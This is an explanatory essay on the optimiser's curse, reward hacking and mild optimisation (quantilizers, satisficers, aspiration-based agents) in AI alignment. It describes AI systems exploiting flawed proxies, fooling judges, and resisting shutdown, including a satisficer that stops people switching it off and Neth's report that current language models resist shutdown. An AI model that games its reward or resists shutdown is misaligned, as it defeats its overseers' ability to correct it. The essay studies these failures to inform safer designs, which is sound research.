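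Here r is the score from each reward model, and a smaller β means more pessimism. When β is very large, the formula gives the average score, and as β approaches 0 it gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula subtracts the variance divided by 2β from the average.

Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 1, and two give it −1. The average is 0.6. The pessimistic score is 0.18 when β is 1 and −0.84 when β is 0.1. The bell-curve version is too harsh when β is small. At β = 0.1 it gives about −2.6, which is lower than any of the ten models' scores.

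Reversing two signs in the formula produces an optimistic score, which rises with uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues derive this score from a Bayesian argument too, so uncertainty about rewards doesn't imply caution unless the designers add a reason to be cautious. Hahami and colleagues also warn that the penalty is useful only if disagreement between the reward models tracks real error. With five reward models, a typical estimate of the variance is off by about 71 per cent. Earlier experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues found that the lowest score can be a worse guide than the average when the reward models are few or too similar.

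Several other recent methods use some form of pessimism. *RewardUQ* (2026) covers reward models that subtract a multiple of their estimated uncertainty, and *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the lowest reward from an ensemble when training directly on preferences. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces rewards when either the AI's value estimates or the human annotators disagree. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6 per cent compared with nine other methods, and safety violations stayed near zero when Singha added noise to the annotations. The tests used simple decision problems and simulated robots, which involve far narrower searches than Yudkowsky has in mind.

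Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, identify a limit that affects all such ensembles. If each judge's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with every other judge's, averaging ten judges reduces the error only as much as 1.8 independent judges would. No number of judges is worth more than two. For errors with tails no heavier than a bell curve's, they also prove a limit on the quality lost by choosing the best of K answers:

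average loss ≤ 2 × √(2 × v × ln K)

where v bounds the spread of the judges' average error. With ten judges, each with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, and 1,000 answers, the limit is 2.4 if their errors are independent and 5.5 if the correlation is 0.5.

Disagreement between the judges can't reveal the errors they share. If every judge overrates flattering answers by 2 points, the scores are the same as they would be if those answers really were 2 points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can distinguish these two cases. Developers need an outside measure of quality, and preferably two whose errors are independent, such as an exact checker and a separate judge. Exact checkers exist for mathematics and for some computer code, but not for most questions about what people value.

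### Wrongly sure, or too cautious to act

Yudkowsky made a similar objection to cautious AIs in general. On Arbital, he says the hope behind them is that the AI will be uncertain wherever its scores diverge from V. The AI's estimate of its own uncertainty is then another proxy, and a wide search will find options where that proxy fails. In some cases the AI will have underestimated its error, and in others it will know T very well but T will differ from V, as with the heroin plan after the brain scan.

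This correction can fail even if the AI underestimates its error on only a few options. Suppose an AI compares a million options that are all worth 0, and it believes that every error has a standard deviation of 1. It is right about all but 100, whose errors have a standard deviation of 10. Following Dearnaley's rule, it subtracts five of its assumed standard deviations from every score. The best of the ordinary options ends up near 0, while the best of the 100 ends up near 20. The AI therefore chooses one of the 100 almost every time, although they make up only one option in 10,000. Subtracting a larger multiple would not help, because it would lower every score equally. If the AI tends to be overconfident about bad options, it will choose a bad one.

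Programmers could respond by making the AI assume that all its errors may be much larger than it thinks. Yudkowsky's second objection is that an AI cautious enough to avoid every real divergence might never act, because almost any useful plan is terrible by some function that the AI can't quite rule out. Its programmers might then switch off the caution in cases that looked safe, and the AI's search would exploit any flaw in their definition of "safe". Refusing to act can also do great harm, for example when the AI runs a hospital.

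Dearnaley expects a cautious AI to investigate a doubtful plan before giving up on it. It could run a small trial, learn how good the results are, and then subtract less for uncertainty. This is a good answer when a trial can measure what people care about, as with a new drug or a bridge. It is weaker when the plan would change the people who have to judge it, or when its worst effects would appear only at full scale. The AI would then have to reject the plan or accept a risk it could not measure.

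## The argument against pure utility maximisation

If an AI's own uncertainty does not reliably protect people from its errors, perhaps they should not want an AI that maximises its predictions of their values at all. The argument for this conclusion has four premises:

1. The AI takes the option with the highest predicted value from a very wide range of options.
2. Its predictions differ from human values somewhere, and no available evidence removes every difference.
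3. The options with the highest scores are mostly ones that the AI has overestimated.
4. These overestimated options are bad, and not merely less good than they seemed.

Therefore, people should not want an AI that purely maximises predicted value.

### Who makes the argument

Yudkowsky wrote on Arbital that powerful optimisation is "strongly liable to blow up" any error in the definition of a utility function. He compares AI alignment to building a rocket, where enormous pressures break things that would survive in less demanding engineering. This is a strong claim about what usually happens, but he doesn't present it as a theorem.

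Worley uses the curse to reject two families of alignment methods. In one, people adjust an AI's algorithm and keep the changes that make it look better aligned. In the other, an AI observes human behaviour and keeps the model of human values that fits best. Both select for something observable that differs from human values, so he expects both to fail.

He also argues that researchers should be quick to reject doubtful methods. He expects advanced AI to bring either enormous benefits or a catastrophe, with little chance of anything in between. Rejecting a method that would have worked only delays the benefits, but trusting one that doesn't work could cause the catastrophe. On this view, the four premises only need to be fairly likely.

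However, Worley's use of the curse also counts against his own proposal. He recommends that researchers design methods for an AI with a mind, and that these methods work on the AI's understanding of the world. But researchers would also have to choose among these methods by observing which AIs seemed aligned. If selecting for the appearance of alignment always fails, these methods fail too. A more modest claim is that such selection fails when it is strong enough. Researchers who compare a dozen designs select far less strongly than an AI that compares billions of plans.

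*Take Goodhart Seriously* reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of machine learning. It divides a trained system's shortfall, as measured by its training objective, into three errors:

- Approximation error: even the best network of the chosen size falls short of the best possible function.
- Estimation error: the training data differ from the world in which people will use the system.
- Optimisation error: training stops before it finds the best network.

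None of these errors can be negative, so they never cancel out. Removing them all would take unlimited data and computing power. The objective also differs from what the developers want. According to the paper, people's preferences often break the rules of expected utility, so there may be no correct function to maximise, and any approach based purely on maximisation is "ultimately bound to fail". Its recommendation is to limit optimisation, which developers could do by ending training early or restricting the network's capacity.

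Two steps in this argument may not support the four premises. First, the paper is about selecting a network during training, whereas the first premise is about a finished AI selecting a plan. A lightly trained AI might still search very widely for plans, and a heavily trained one might not maximise anything. Second, if training never produces exactly the system its objective describes, it is also unlikely to produce an exact maximiser of that objective.

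Second, the paper calls it a "plausible default" that further optimisation will eventually do harm. Its reason is that a system's errors can grow in any of the many respects that the objective leaves open, so the distribution of errors probably has a heavier tail than that of true value. This is a fair reason to worry, but nobody has measured those tails in a general-purpose AI, and the lack of measurements is not evidence that they are heavy. Kwa and colleagues tested two small reward models and found results consistent with light tails.

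### A dilemma about utility functions

Neth starts from decision theory, a method for maximising a utility function once somebody has supplied one. A broad utility function depends on everything people care about. It may be accurate, but nobody can write it down, so people can't apply the theory to it. A narrow one depends on a few measurable things, such as money. People can write it down, but they shouldn't maximise it, because doing so eventually harms whatever it leaves out.

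He compares this to an old dispute about induction. Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel had built formal systems of inductive reasoning, and Nelson Goodman objected that somebody still had to choose their basic concepts. Some choices give absurd predictions. Carnap agreed that choosing the concepts required a further theory.

One possible solution is to avoid writing down a utility function. Mathematicians have proved that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms of consistency behaves as if they were maximising some utility function. A person who follows the axioms therefore has a utility function without having to specify one. Neth replies that the axioms give very little guidance, because an AI that consistently preferred a world without people would also obey them.

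Another possible solution is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this works in their model if the proxy always includes the features to which true value is currently most and least sensitive, and all other features stay fixed. The AI then gives up only things that matter little to gain things that matter a lot. But someone would have to measure every feature and its effect on true value, which would make a proxy mostly unnecessary.

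Neth is more sympathetic to what he calls "chill optimization", in which people maximise the best proxy they have, stop when things start to get worse, build a better proxy and repeat. They only need to know whether true value is rising or falling. Even that may be hard to tell if the harm appears late, or if something unrelated, such as a natural disaster, is also making things worse. The plan also assumes that the AI will let people stop it.

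The dilemma does not clearly cover a learned U, because a network can represent a broad function that nobody could write down. Neth answers that learning people's preferences seems no easier than constructing a proxy. That may be true, but learning U changes what can go wrong. Neth relies on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, which covers a U that omits something people care about. If a learned U omits nothing they care about, the danger comes instead from badly wrong weights or from large errors about a few unusual options.

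His conclusion is also weaker than Yudkowsky's. He thinks maximising a fixed proxy goes wrong in the long run, but that using one may be fine for people who don't optimise too hard. He worries more about AI than about human institutions because developers optimise AI systems so heavily, and a system used worldwide can do more harm than one person with a bad target.

### Whether a capable AI has to search for the highest score

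A pure maximiser satisfies the first premise by definition. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, agrees that an AI would fail if it compared all possible plans and chose the one with the highest score, but he denies that a capable AI has to work this way.

He asks us to imagine a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or she could make him care only about plans that she would rate as hard work. At first, the boy behaves the same in both cases. But if he cares only about her ratings, he starts to look for weaknesses in her judgement as he gets cleverer. Perhaps she has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously prefers plans that involve the gym, so he spends more time there. Eventually he finds an odd pattern of marks on a blackboard for which his model of her returns a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. A boy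 who cares about working hard has no reason to look for such a pattern, because drawing it wouldn't get any work done.

Turner concludes that values guide a search and are not usually what the search maximises. A person who likes sweets has many small habits that lead to sweets, and would still like them after losing one of those habits. The person's brain doesn't need to give every conceivable plan a sensible score. An AI that cared about diamonds in this way would predict that inventing a plan to fool its own judgement would produce no diamonds, so it would think about something else. Turner sketches an AI of this kind that starts with no plan, considers five possible changes at a time, and keeps the first one it expects to lead to more diamonds.

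He also gives an example from his own life. He understands his brother's values imperfectly, but he is confident that if he himself became far more intelligent, he would still give his brother a good life. If imperfect care always led to disaster under strong optimisation, he would have to expect his brother's life to go badly. The example has some force, although nobody has yet tested such a prediction.

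A search can exploit errors without listing all the options. Arbital makes this point about gradient ascent, in which an AI improves a plan through small steps that raise its score. If some plans have scores that are too high, the steps lead towards those plans. Turner's diamond maker also repeats small improvements until it can find no more, so it could move towards errors in the same way.

Turner would answer that the AI can notice the drift and avoid it. This works only if the AI can recognise the error. Suppose its concept of a diamond wrongly includes some cheap crystal. A plan to fill warehouses with the crystal would then look excellent, and the AI would see no reason to avoid it. Several readers made this objection, and one added that the problem begins in training. If the AI puts a photograph of diamonds in front of its camera and people are fooled into rewarding it, it may learn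 to care about photographs.

The same limit applies to human values. An AI that reflects on its own thinking can avoid plans for which U is higher than its formal target T, because those plans are mistakes by its own standards. It has no such reason to avoid plans for which T is higher than V. Turner's objection therefore narrows the argument but does not refute it. Many capable AIs may never search for the highest score, but those that do are still subject to the curse, and the rest can still be dangerous if they care about the wrong thing.

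### Better predictions and wider searches

The second premise is almost certainly true, but it is weak, because a single wrong score anywhere is enough to satisfy it. The harm depends on the largest error among the options the AI can reach. If that error is small, even a perfect maximiser does almost as well as possible. An optimist can therefore accept the premise and hope that better models will make the remaining errors harmless.

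Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* gives some grounds for this hope. Language models learn from so much human writing that they acquire concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early in training. Natural selection, by contrast, could not make people aim directly at spreading their genes, because nobody had that concept until recently. Carlsmith also notes that image classifiers are still reliable enough for many uses, even though adversarial examples that would not fool a person can fool them. He thinks anyone who counts an AI's strange behaviour in new situations as evidence for pessimism should also count its good behaviour there as evidence for optimism.

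Unlike a classifier, whose users choose which images to give it, a maximiser selects the options it scores highest, so its accuracy on those options matters more than its average accuracy. A better model may also come with a wider search, which counteracts the improvement by finding more options that the model overrates.

A better model makes a maximiser safer only if its smaller errors outweigh the effect of searching more options. Suppose a new model halves every error but is used to compare 10 billion equally good options instead of a million. If the old errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the expected disappointment falls from 4.9 to 3.2. If instead the chance of an old error above x was 1/x², the largest error typically rises from about 1,000 to about 50,000.

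### From overestimated to bad

The third premise holds on average for an AI that doesn't correct its estimates, or corrects them using wrong beliefs about its errors. The fourth is much harder to defend. In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, Armstrong separates two claims about proxies. The first is that maximising U raises V less than maximising V would, which is a tautology. The second is that V eventually starts to fall as the AI pushes U higher, which is true only for some pairs of functions.

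A little algebra shows why the second claim needs separate support. Suppose that V falls under strong optimisation of U, and define another function:

W = 2U − V

If U overrates an option by 10 points compared with V, it underrates the same option by 10 points compared with W. In familiar situations, where U and V agree, W agrees with both, so we can't tell from good results there whether people's true values resemble V or W. If they resembled W, a maximiser of U would do better than it predicted.

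Nobody believes that human values resemble W, because we know something about human values. For instance, people need many different things, and an enormous amount of one rarely makes up for the complete loss of another. The fourth premise depends on such knowledge and does not follow just from the fact that U is a proxy.

Yudkowsky concedes that the fourth premise fails when predicted and true value follow bell curves and tend to rise together, because the option with the highest predicted value is then still the best choice. If errors are independent, whatever their distribution, strong selection is at worst no better than picking at random. It does worse than random only if large overestimates are concentrated among bad options, for example because U ignores something people need.

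### Whether the fault lies in the beliefs

Someone could accept all four premises about a particular AI and still reject the conclusion, because maximising is the best rule for an AI whose beliefs are correct. On this view, an AI that chooses badly has bad beliefs, and its designers should correct those beliefs and let it keep maximising. Demski replies that designers cannot expect an AI much smaller than the world to have beliefs that good.

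Maximisation can be the best rule for an AI with accurate beliefs and still be a mistake for a designer who can't check those beliefs, because the rule for choosing determines how much harm a bad belief does. In Yudkowsky's example of ten options, a maximiser with an accurate prior gets 10 on average. One that wrongly believes such options are worth 50 on average gets −20, and an AI that picks at random gets −5. If these are the only possibilities, a designer who can't tell which prior the AI has should choose maximisation only if the accurate one is more likely than not.

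### When an extreme choice is right

Armstrong's robot is 50.1 per cent sure that people want it in the left-hand square, so it goes there for ever. Armstrong defends this extreme choice on the grounds that people would have agreed to it beforehand. His defence assumes that the function people really hold is equally likely to turn out to be the more probable or the less probable of the two. On that assumption, always following the more probable function earns half a point per turn on average, more than the robot could earn by alternating.

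The defence fails if the AI's probabilities are biased against the true function. Many learning methods are biased towards simple hypotheses, and human values are probably complicated. If the AI ranks the true function as most likely only one time in ten, following the top-ranked function earns a tenth of a point per turn on average, far less than the robot could earn by alternating between squares and staying a long time in each. Armstrong thinks that people who fear an AI's extreme choices often have this situation in mind.

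Bias can also come from what is easy to achieve. An AI that considers many possible utility functions will find some much easier to satisfy than others, and will devote most of its resources to those. Armstrong compares this to the winner's curse. Filling the world with people who tick a box marked "flourishing" is easier than helping them to flourish, so the AI may put far more effort into a function that counts ticks than the function's probability justifies. Armstrong proposes putting all the functions on a comparable scale. He says this removes the problem entirely, though the standard ways of doing it all introduce small distortions.

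Whether an extreme choice is harmful also depends on how far the possible functions conflict. In another version of the example, the robot can reach a square worth 1.5 by the left-hand function and −0.1 by the right-hand one, or its mirror image on the other side. The robot chooses the first square, which has an expected score of 0.70 per turn but loses people 0.1 per turn if the right-hand function is the true one. People would still have agreed to this beforehand if the probabilities were unbiased. But if the robot favoured the true function only one time in ten, they would average 0.06 per turn.

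If good compromises are available, small errors in the probabilities the AI assigns to different utility functions make little difference, because it chooses an outcome that scores fairly well on all of them. But if the functions are directly opposed, a tiny change in the probabilities can move the AI from one extreme to the other. In Armstrong's example, one function is maximised by having as many flourishing lives as possible and the other only by preventing suffering.

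His last condition concerns diminishing returns. He points out that a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both. An AI whose functions all treat value as proportional to quantity will miss this, and people are right to fear its extreme choices. He concludes that people fear these choices because they know something about their values that the AI's goal leaves out. If they can say what it is, they can add it to the goal. The argument against maximisation is therefore strongest for what people know about their values but can't express, or haven't yet discovered.

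A reader added that the robot in these examples can never find out which function is correct. If it could, it would usually do better to find out before committing itself. Armstrong agreed.

### What every side can accept

In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Carlsmith concedes that if an AI's long-term goals are not exactly right and it optimises for them extremely hard, the result will be roughly worthless by human standards. But he denies that anyone needs to build such an AI.

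He would prefer an AI that follows instructions and, whatever the long-term results, refuses to do certain things, such as resist being switched off. Such refusals leave more room for error, because the AI's concepts can be odd or slightly wrong as long as it refuses in the dangerous situations it actually meets. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that such an AI is a better first aim than one with perfect values, but they expect attempts to build it to fail too.

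They largely agree about the maximiser itself but disagree about whether people can build a safe alternative. The weakest form of the conclusion is that people should not let an AI take whatever scores highest on a learned U, from far more options than they can check, unless they have good reason to believe that the largest errors in U are small or that the AI has corrected for them properly. Yudkowsky thinks nobody has such a reason. Armstrong thinks people could have one if an AI met his conditions. Turner and Carlsmith would build a different kind of AI in any case.

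## Agents that stop short of maximising

Designers can also keep a learned U and have the AI optimise it less hard, which researchers call mild or soft optimisation. This approach allows for some errors in U but requires something else that people can trust, such as a collection of ordinary options or a reliable sign that things are getting worse.

### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the best-known design in a 2016 paper. A quantilizer is an agent that picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted set of options, not the single best. It needs a base distribution, γ, which gives every option a probability, such as the chance that a person would choose it. It also needs a fraction q between 0 and 1. The algorithm has three steps:

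1. Rank all the options by U.
2. Starting from the top, keep options until their probabilities under γ add up to q.
3. Pick one of these options at random, in proportion to its probability under γ.

If q is 1, the agent imitates the base distribution γ. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser, but only over the options that γ includes.

Let P(a) be the probability that the quantilizer picks option a. This is γ(a)/q for an option that it keeps and 0 for one that it discards, while an option on the boundary falls in between. So for every option:

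P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm that option a does in ways U fails to count. Nobody has to know what c is, as long as it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all options gives:

average harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × average harm from the base distribution

According to MIRI's summary of the paper, picking from the top 1 per cent does at most 100 times as much harm, on average, as sampling from γ itself. No other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher average U. The unknown harm might come from a single option, so any rule with the guarantee must give each option a probability of at most γ(a)/q. A quantilizer achieves the highest average U under that cap by giving the top-ranked options as much probability as the cap allows.

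Taylor's paper mentions an AI that tries to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Suppose, with invented numbers, that γ covers 10,000 equally likely trading plans of the kind human traders make. One of them, the plan with the highest predicted profit, would cause a crash that costs other people £1 billion. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the 100 plans with the highest predicted profit.

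| How the AI chooses | Chance of a crash | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the base distribution | 0.01% | £100,000 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 1% | £10 million |
| Maximiser | 100% | £1 billion |

The quantilizer is far safer than the maximiser, but it can be 100 times as dangerous as an ordinary trader. If all 100 of the top plans caused a crash, the quantilizer would cause one every time, while a trader picking at random would cause one 1 per cent of the time. The guarantee therefore offers little protection unless disasters are very rare in the base distribution.

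The risk of even a very rare disaster adds up over many decisions. If γ leads to disaster once in a million decisions, 10,000 decisions carry a 1 per cent risk. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 may raise the risk per decision to one in 10,000, and the risk over 10,000 decisions to 63 per cent.

### What a quantilizer gives up

When errors are harmless, a quantilizer achieves less value than a maximiser. In the earlier example with bell curves for both value and error, the option with the highest U out of a million was worth about 3.4 on average, while a random pick from the top 1 per cent by U was worth about 1.9.

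Taylor also showed how to choose q. If U overestimates V by at most k on average across the base distribution, then by the same proof it overestimates V for the quantilizer's choice by at most k/q on average. In the table, U follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and k is 0.01.

| q | Average U of the choice | Largest average overestimate | Guaranteed average V |
|---|---|---|---|
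| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| 0.026 | 2.32 | 0.38 | 1.94 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10 | −6.63 |

The best guarantee comes from a q of about 0.026, and selecting more strongly than that weakens the guarantee. To find this value, designers need to know k, the average error on ordinary options. They can estimate k more easily than the largest error anywhere, because they can draw ordinary options from γ and check them.

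A poorly chosen q can miss most of the benefit of selection. In the earlier example with power-law errors, half the options are worth 1 and half are worth −1. The average V is 0.80 among the top five-ninths of options by U, but only about 0.20 among the top 1 per cent.

The guarantee weakens when U can also underrate options. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, assumes that U exceeds V by no more than k on average in human demonstrations of a task, and that U never underrates any option by more than c. The quantilizer then satisfies:

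average V ≥ average U − k/q − c × (1 − q)/q

With q = 0.01, this subtracts 100k + 99c from the average U. Underrating matters because options that are better than U predicts can offset harmful ones in the demonstrations' average, and the quantilizer may select the harmful ones without the options that offset them. If U can both underrate and overrate options without limit, imitating the demonstrations has the best guarantee. If only overrating is limited, either imitation or maximisation has a better guarantee than quantilizing.

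Taylor had raised a related worry about ordinary actions whose long-term effects are very large in both directions. Suppose half of them eventually do 1,000 units of good and half do 1,000 units of harm. The good and harm balance out for a person who can't tell which actions are which. But the average harm is 500 if the good is left out, and with q = 0.01 the guarantee only limits average harm to 100 times that, or 50,000. This limit gives no protection, because no action does more than 1,000 units of harm.

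### Many decisions in a row

A quantilizer that makes two separate decisions with q = 0.01 can make a harmful pair of actions 10,000 times as likely as the base distribution would. This doesn't matter if the total harm is just the sum of the harms from each action. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* makes an assumption of that kind and extends quantilizing to tasks with many steps. It gives an algorithm that finds the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

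Actions that are harmless individually can be harmful together. In an example of Taylor's, an AI buys or sells one share every minute, and another computer records each trade as a 0 or a 1, then runs the record as a program after a million trades. Each trade is harmless and no more than twice as likely as under random trading, but together the trades could form the code for a dangerous AI.

Designers can avoid this by having the AI quantilize once over complete plans for the whole period. The original guarantee then applies to the whole plan. However, if a plan covers a million decisions, selecting it from the top 1 per cent of plans changes most of those decisions very little, so the AI achieves less.

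### Tests in three games

Carey tested quantilizers in three computer games, each with a flawed score as the proxy. In the first, a car has to reach a finish line, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. In the second, a one-legged robot has to hop forwards, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forwards. In the third, a pinball game, a player can score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer wants to prevent.

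The maximisers exploited all three proxies. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, the robot leaned forwards and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. Carey built the quantilizers by training networks to imitate only the human games with the highest proxy scores. The quantilizers got a better true score than the maximisers in every game.

The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation of all the human games. Only the hopping robot with q = 0.01 clearly beat it, and in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only game in which the theory gave a guarantee, yet quantilizing didn't help there. The networks only approximated a true quantilizer, and q = 0.01 left very few games to imitate, for instance about 38 of the 3,835 recorded for hopping. The tests support stopping short of maximisation more than they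 support quantilizing in particular.

### Quantilizing with language models

A language model already assigns a probability to every text, so it can serve as the base distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests building a quantilizer by sampling from such a model conditional on the output meeting some criterion, such as being in the top 1 per cent by U. Every output that meets this criterion becomes exactly 100 times as likely, as the algorithm requires. According to the essay, however, quantilizing probably doesn't add much safety.

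Best-of-n sampling, which developers already use, has a similar guarantee. An answer can be picked only if the model writes it in one of n attempts, and the chance of that is at most n times the answer's normal probability. Picking the best of 100 answers therefore makes no answer more than 100 times as likely. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the average gold score still fell once n was large enough, so a limit on harm does not ensure that choosing from more answers improves the result.

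A cap on each answer's probability is stricter than a penalty on KL divergence. In the earlier power-law example, a KL of 0.003 nats was enough to raise the chance of an enormous reward from one in 10^18 to one in 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise it to at most one in 10^16.

Sampling becomes too slow when q is tiny. To find one option in the top trillionth, a quantilizer would need about a trillion samples, so designers would have to train a network to find such options directly. One idea is to train a second network to predict whether each action came from the AI or from the base distribution, and to penalise the AI when the second network can tell the difference. But the second network could fail to detect some kinds of unusual action, and the AI's search could exploit this.

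In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, an advocate of risk-averse AIs called training a quantilizer an open problem. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* nevertheless recommended quantilizers in August 2026 as one possible way forward. Its reason, which it did not test, was that people might find such an AI easier to redirect after discovering a mistake in its values.

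The AI Safety Camp team showed that maximisation is best for an AI with correct beliefs, but they turned to soft optimisation because a real AI's beliefs will be wrong. The *AISC team report* points out that stochastic gradient descent, a common training method, is already soft. It improves a network in small steps, each based on a random sample of data. If the steps stay the same size, the network keeps wandering around the best setting without settling there. But this softness affects which network comes out of training, and the finished network may still search hard for plans.

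The team also found that a quantilizer may rarely pick anything close to the best option. If the options vary in many dimensions around a smooth peak, nearly all of the top 1 per cent lie just above the cutoff. Similarly, 99.4 per cent of the volume of a 100-dimensional ball lies in the outer 5 per cent of its radius. The AI would then avoid most extreme options but seldom benefit from a very good one. The team was unsure whether real options have this structure.

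### Satisficing

A satisficer accepts any option whose score reaches a set threshold. If an AI needs a plan that will produce at least 100 smiles, it can stop as soon as it finds a good joke. But a plan to arrange matter into 10^30 molecular smiling faces also passes the threshold, and the rule doesn't rank the joke above it. The AI's choice between them depends on how it searches.

An AI that aims to be very sure of reaching its threshold may have a reason to choose the extreme option. An AI with a goal of only a few trillion paperclips could still expect people to switch it off, and stopping them might be the most reliable way to get the paperclips. A satisficer might also build a maximiser, because a maximiser would easily reach the threshold. Taylor's design is meant to keep the idea of "good enough" while making bizarre options unlikely.

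### Aiming at a set level

*Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024) describes AIs that aim for a set level, called an aspiration, and should neither fall short of it nor exceed it on average. In the simplest algorithm, given in *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, the AI calculates before acting the lowest and highest average totals it could achieve from each situation. It can meet any aspiration between the two.

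One crude method is to toss a weighted coin and then either maximise or minimise. For an AI that had to return the Earth to its pre-industrial temperature, this could mean choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with the right temperature on average. The actual algorithm uses intermediate actions:

1. Pick two possible actions and give each an achievable aspiration, one at or below the target and the other at or above it.
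2. Choose between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal to the target.
3. After acting, set a new aspiration at the same relative position in the new range. For example, an aspiration a quarter of the way up the old range moves to a quarter of the way up the new one.

Suppose an AI should bring home 2.5 apples on average. It can stay at home, walk to the market, or take a bus that arrives before closing time two times in three. At the market it can buy three apples or six. If it considers staying at home and walking, it walks with probability 5/6 and buys three apples, which averages 2.5. If it considers the bus, it can average between two and four apples, and 2.5 is a quarter of the way up that range. It takes the bus and, if it arrives in time, aims for 3.75 apples, which is a quarter of the way from three to six. To average 3.75, it buys three apples with probability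 3/4 and six with probability 1/4. Since it arrives in time two times in three, the overall average is again 2.5.

The algorithm provably meets its target on average if the AI's model of the world is correct and the target is achievable. But it controls only the average, so an AI that can buy up to one apple a day and aims for one apple over two days might end up with none, one or two. The algorithm also leaves open the choice of actions in the first step, and Heitzig's team wants to use this freedom for safety, for example by favouring actions with little impact on the rest of the world.

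*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several measures at once. A person might ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, at no more than one euro each. The AI aims for any average result that meets this request, without combining the measures into a single score. It can then use safety criteria to choose among the acceptable actions. These criteria are heuristics, however, and the mathematical guarantee is only that the average result will meet the request.

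### How much damage maximisation does

Heitzig's project also built two models of what happens when an AI maximises a misspecified utility function. In one, an AI shops for a household with a fixed budget. The household's utility is the sum, over all goods, of each good's importance times the logarithm of the amount bought. The best plan is to divide the budget in proportion to the goods' importance. If the AI misjudges the goods' importance, the household loses utility in proportion to the KL divergence between the correct division and the AI's.

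Suppose an AI divides a household's budget between two equally important goods. If it thinks one is three times as important as the other, it spends 75 per cent of the budget on that good, which is as bad for the household as losing 13 per cent of the budget. Spending 99 per cent on one good is as bad as losing 80 per cent of the budget, and if the AI leaves out a good entirely, the loss is infinite.

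The team then generated 1,000 ways to divide a budget and ranked them by the AI's estimates. With moderate errors, the average true utility rose all the way to the top. With much larger errors, it rose until about the 95th percentile and then fell sharply, so always choosing the plan at that percentile would have been better than always choosing the top one. In that case, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 would have drawn only from the top 50 plans, where the decline occurred, whereas an AI aiming at a set level could have avoided them.

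In the other model, a person ranks 20 examples with occasional mistakes, and the AI uses this ranking to estimate a utility function over five quantities. The team ran 100 simulations, testing the estimate on 1,000 new states in each. The state that the AI ranked highest was truly among the best tenth in about a quarter of the simulations, but among the worst fifth in about another quarter. A random pick would be in the worst fifth 20 per cent of the time, though with only 100 simulations this difference could be due to chance.

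### Staying close to approved examples

Another approach is to let an AI choose only options that closely resemble ones people have already approved. Taylor suggests that a classifier trained on smiling and frowning people should abstain from classifying molecular smiling faces, because they are so unlike its training examples. An AI that treated abstention as a veto would never consider the faces, however high their U.

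"Closely resemble" is hard to define. Suppose a classifier wrongly approves one strange plan in a million. An AI that searches a billion strange plans will find about 1,000 that pass, and it will choose the one with the highest U. The approach is safer when the AI generates only a few plans, or generates them the way people do.

### Stopping when things get worse

In Neth's "chill optimization", people maximise a proxy until things get worse and then replace it. This needs no base distribution, but its guarantees are weaker than those of the other designs. True value might start falling immediately, and even if each new proxy brings some improvement, the process may never reach the best state.

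Neth's two-feature world of happiness and beauty shows how much could be lost if people notice a bad proxy late. Suppose an AI starts at the best state, with about 3.32 of each feature, and maximises happiness alone, and people notice only after true value has fallen by a tenth. By then happiness has risen to 4 and beauty has fallen to 2. People have lost little if they can restore the beauty, but if the loss is permanent, optimisation of the next proxy starts from a worse state.

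Neth finds the plan plausible for public policy, although laws and institutions may keep a failing target in place. For AI, the plan depends on an off switch. Neth cites some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though he notes that part of this may be role-play. He still thinks that building an AI that allows shutdown is arguably easier than finding the best proxy for every situation. The formal early-stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues can be applied without anyone noticing a decline, but it requires a limit on how wrong the proxy is.

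### Errors in the definition of mild

Yudkowsky favours research on mild optimisation but warns that a powerful search may find any loophole in the definition of "mild". If designers penalise an AI for its impact on the world, for example, they need a measure of impact. The AI then looks for plans that score high on U and low on measured impact, and some of those plans will have a large real impact.

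An exact quantilizer largely avoids this objection because it doesn't search for plans that satisfy a definition of "mild", and its guarantee holds for every possible harm, including those nobody has thought of. The objection does apply to a network that only approximates a quantilizer, and to the safety criteria that an aspiration-based AI uses to choose its actions.

### Where the base distribution comes from

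Human behaviour is the obvious source for γ, but a very good model of one person may predict a single action with near certainty, which would leave the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. If the model is less certain, the spread of its predictions may reflect gaps in the model's information more than the range of things the person might sensibly do.

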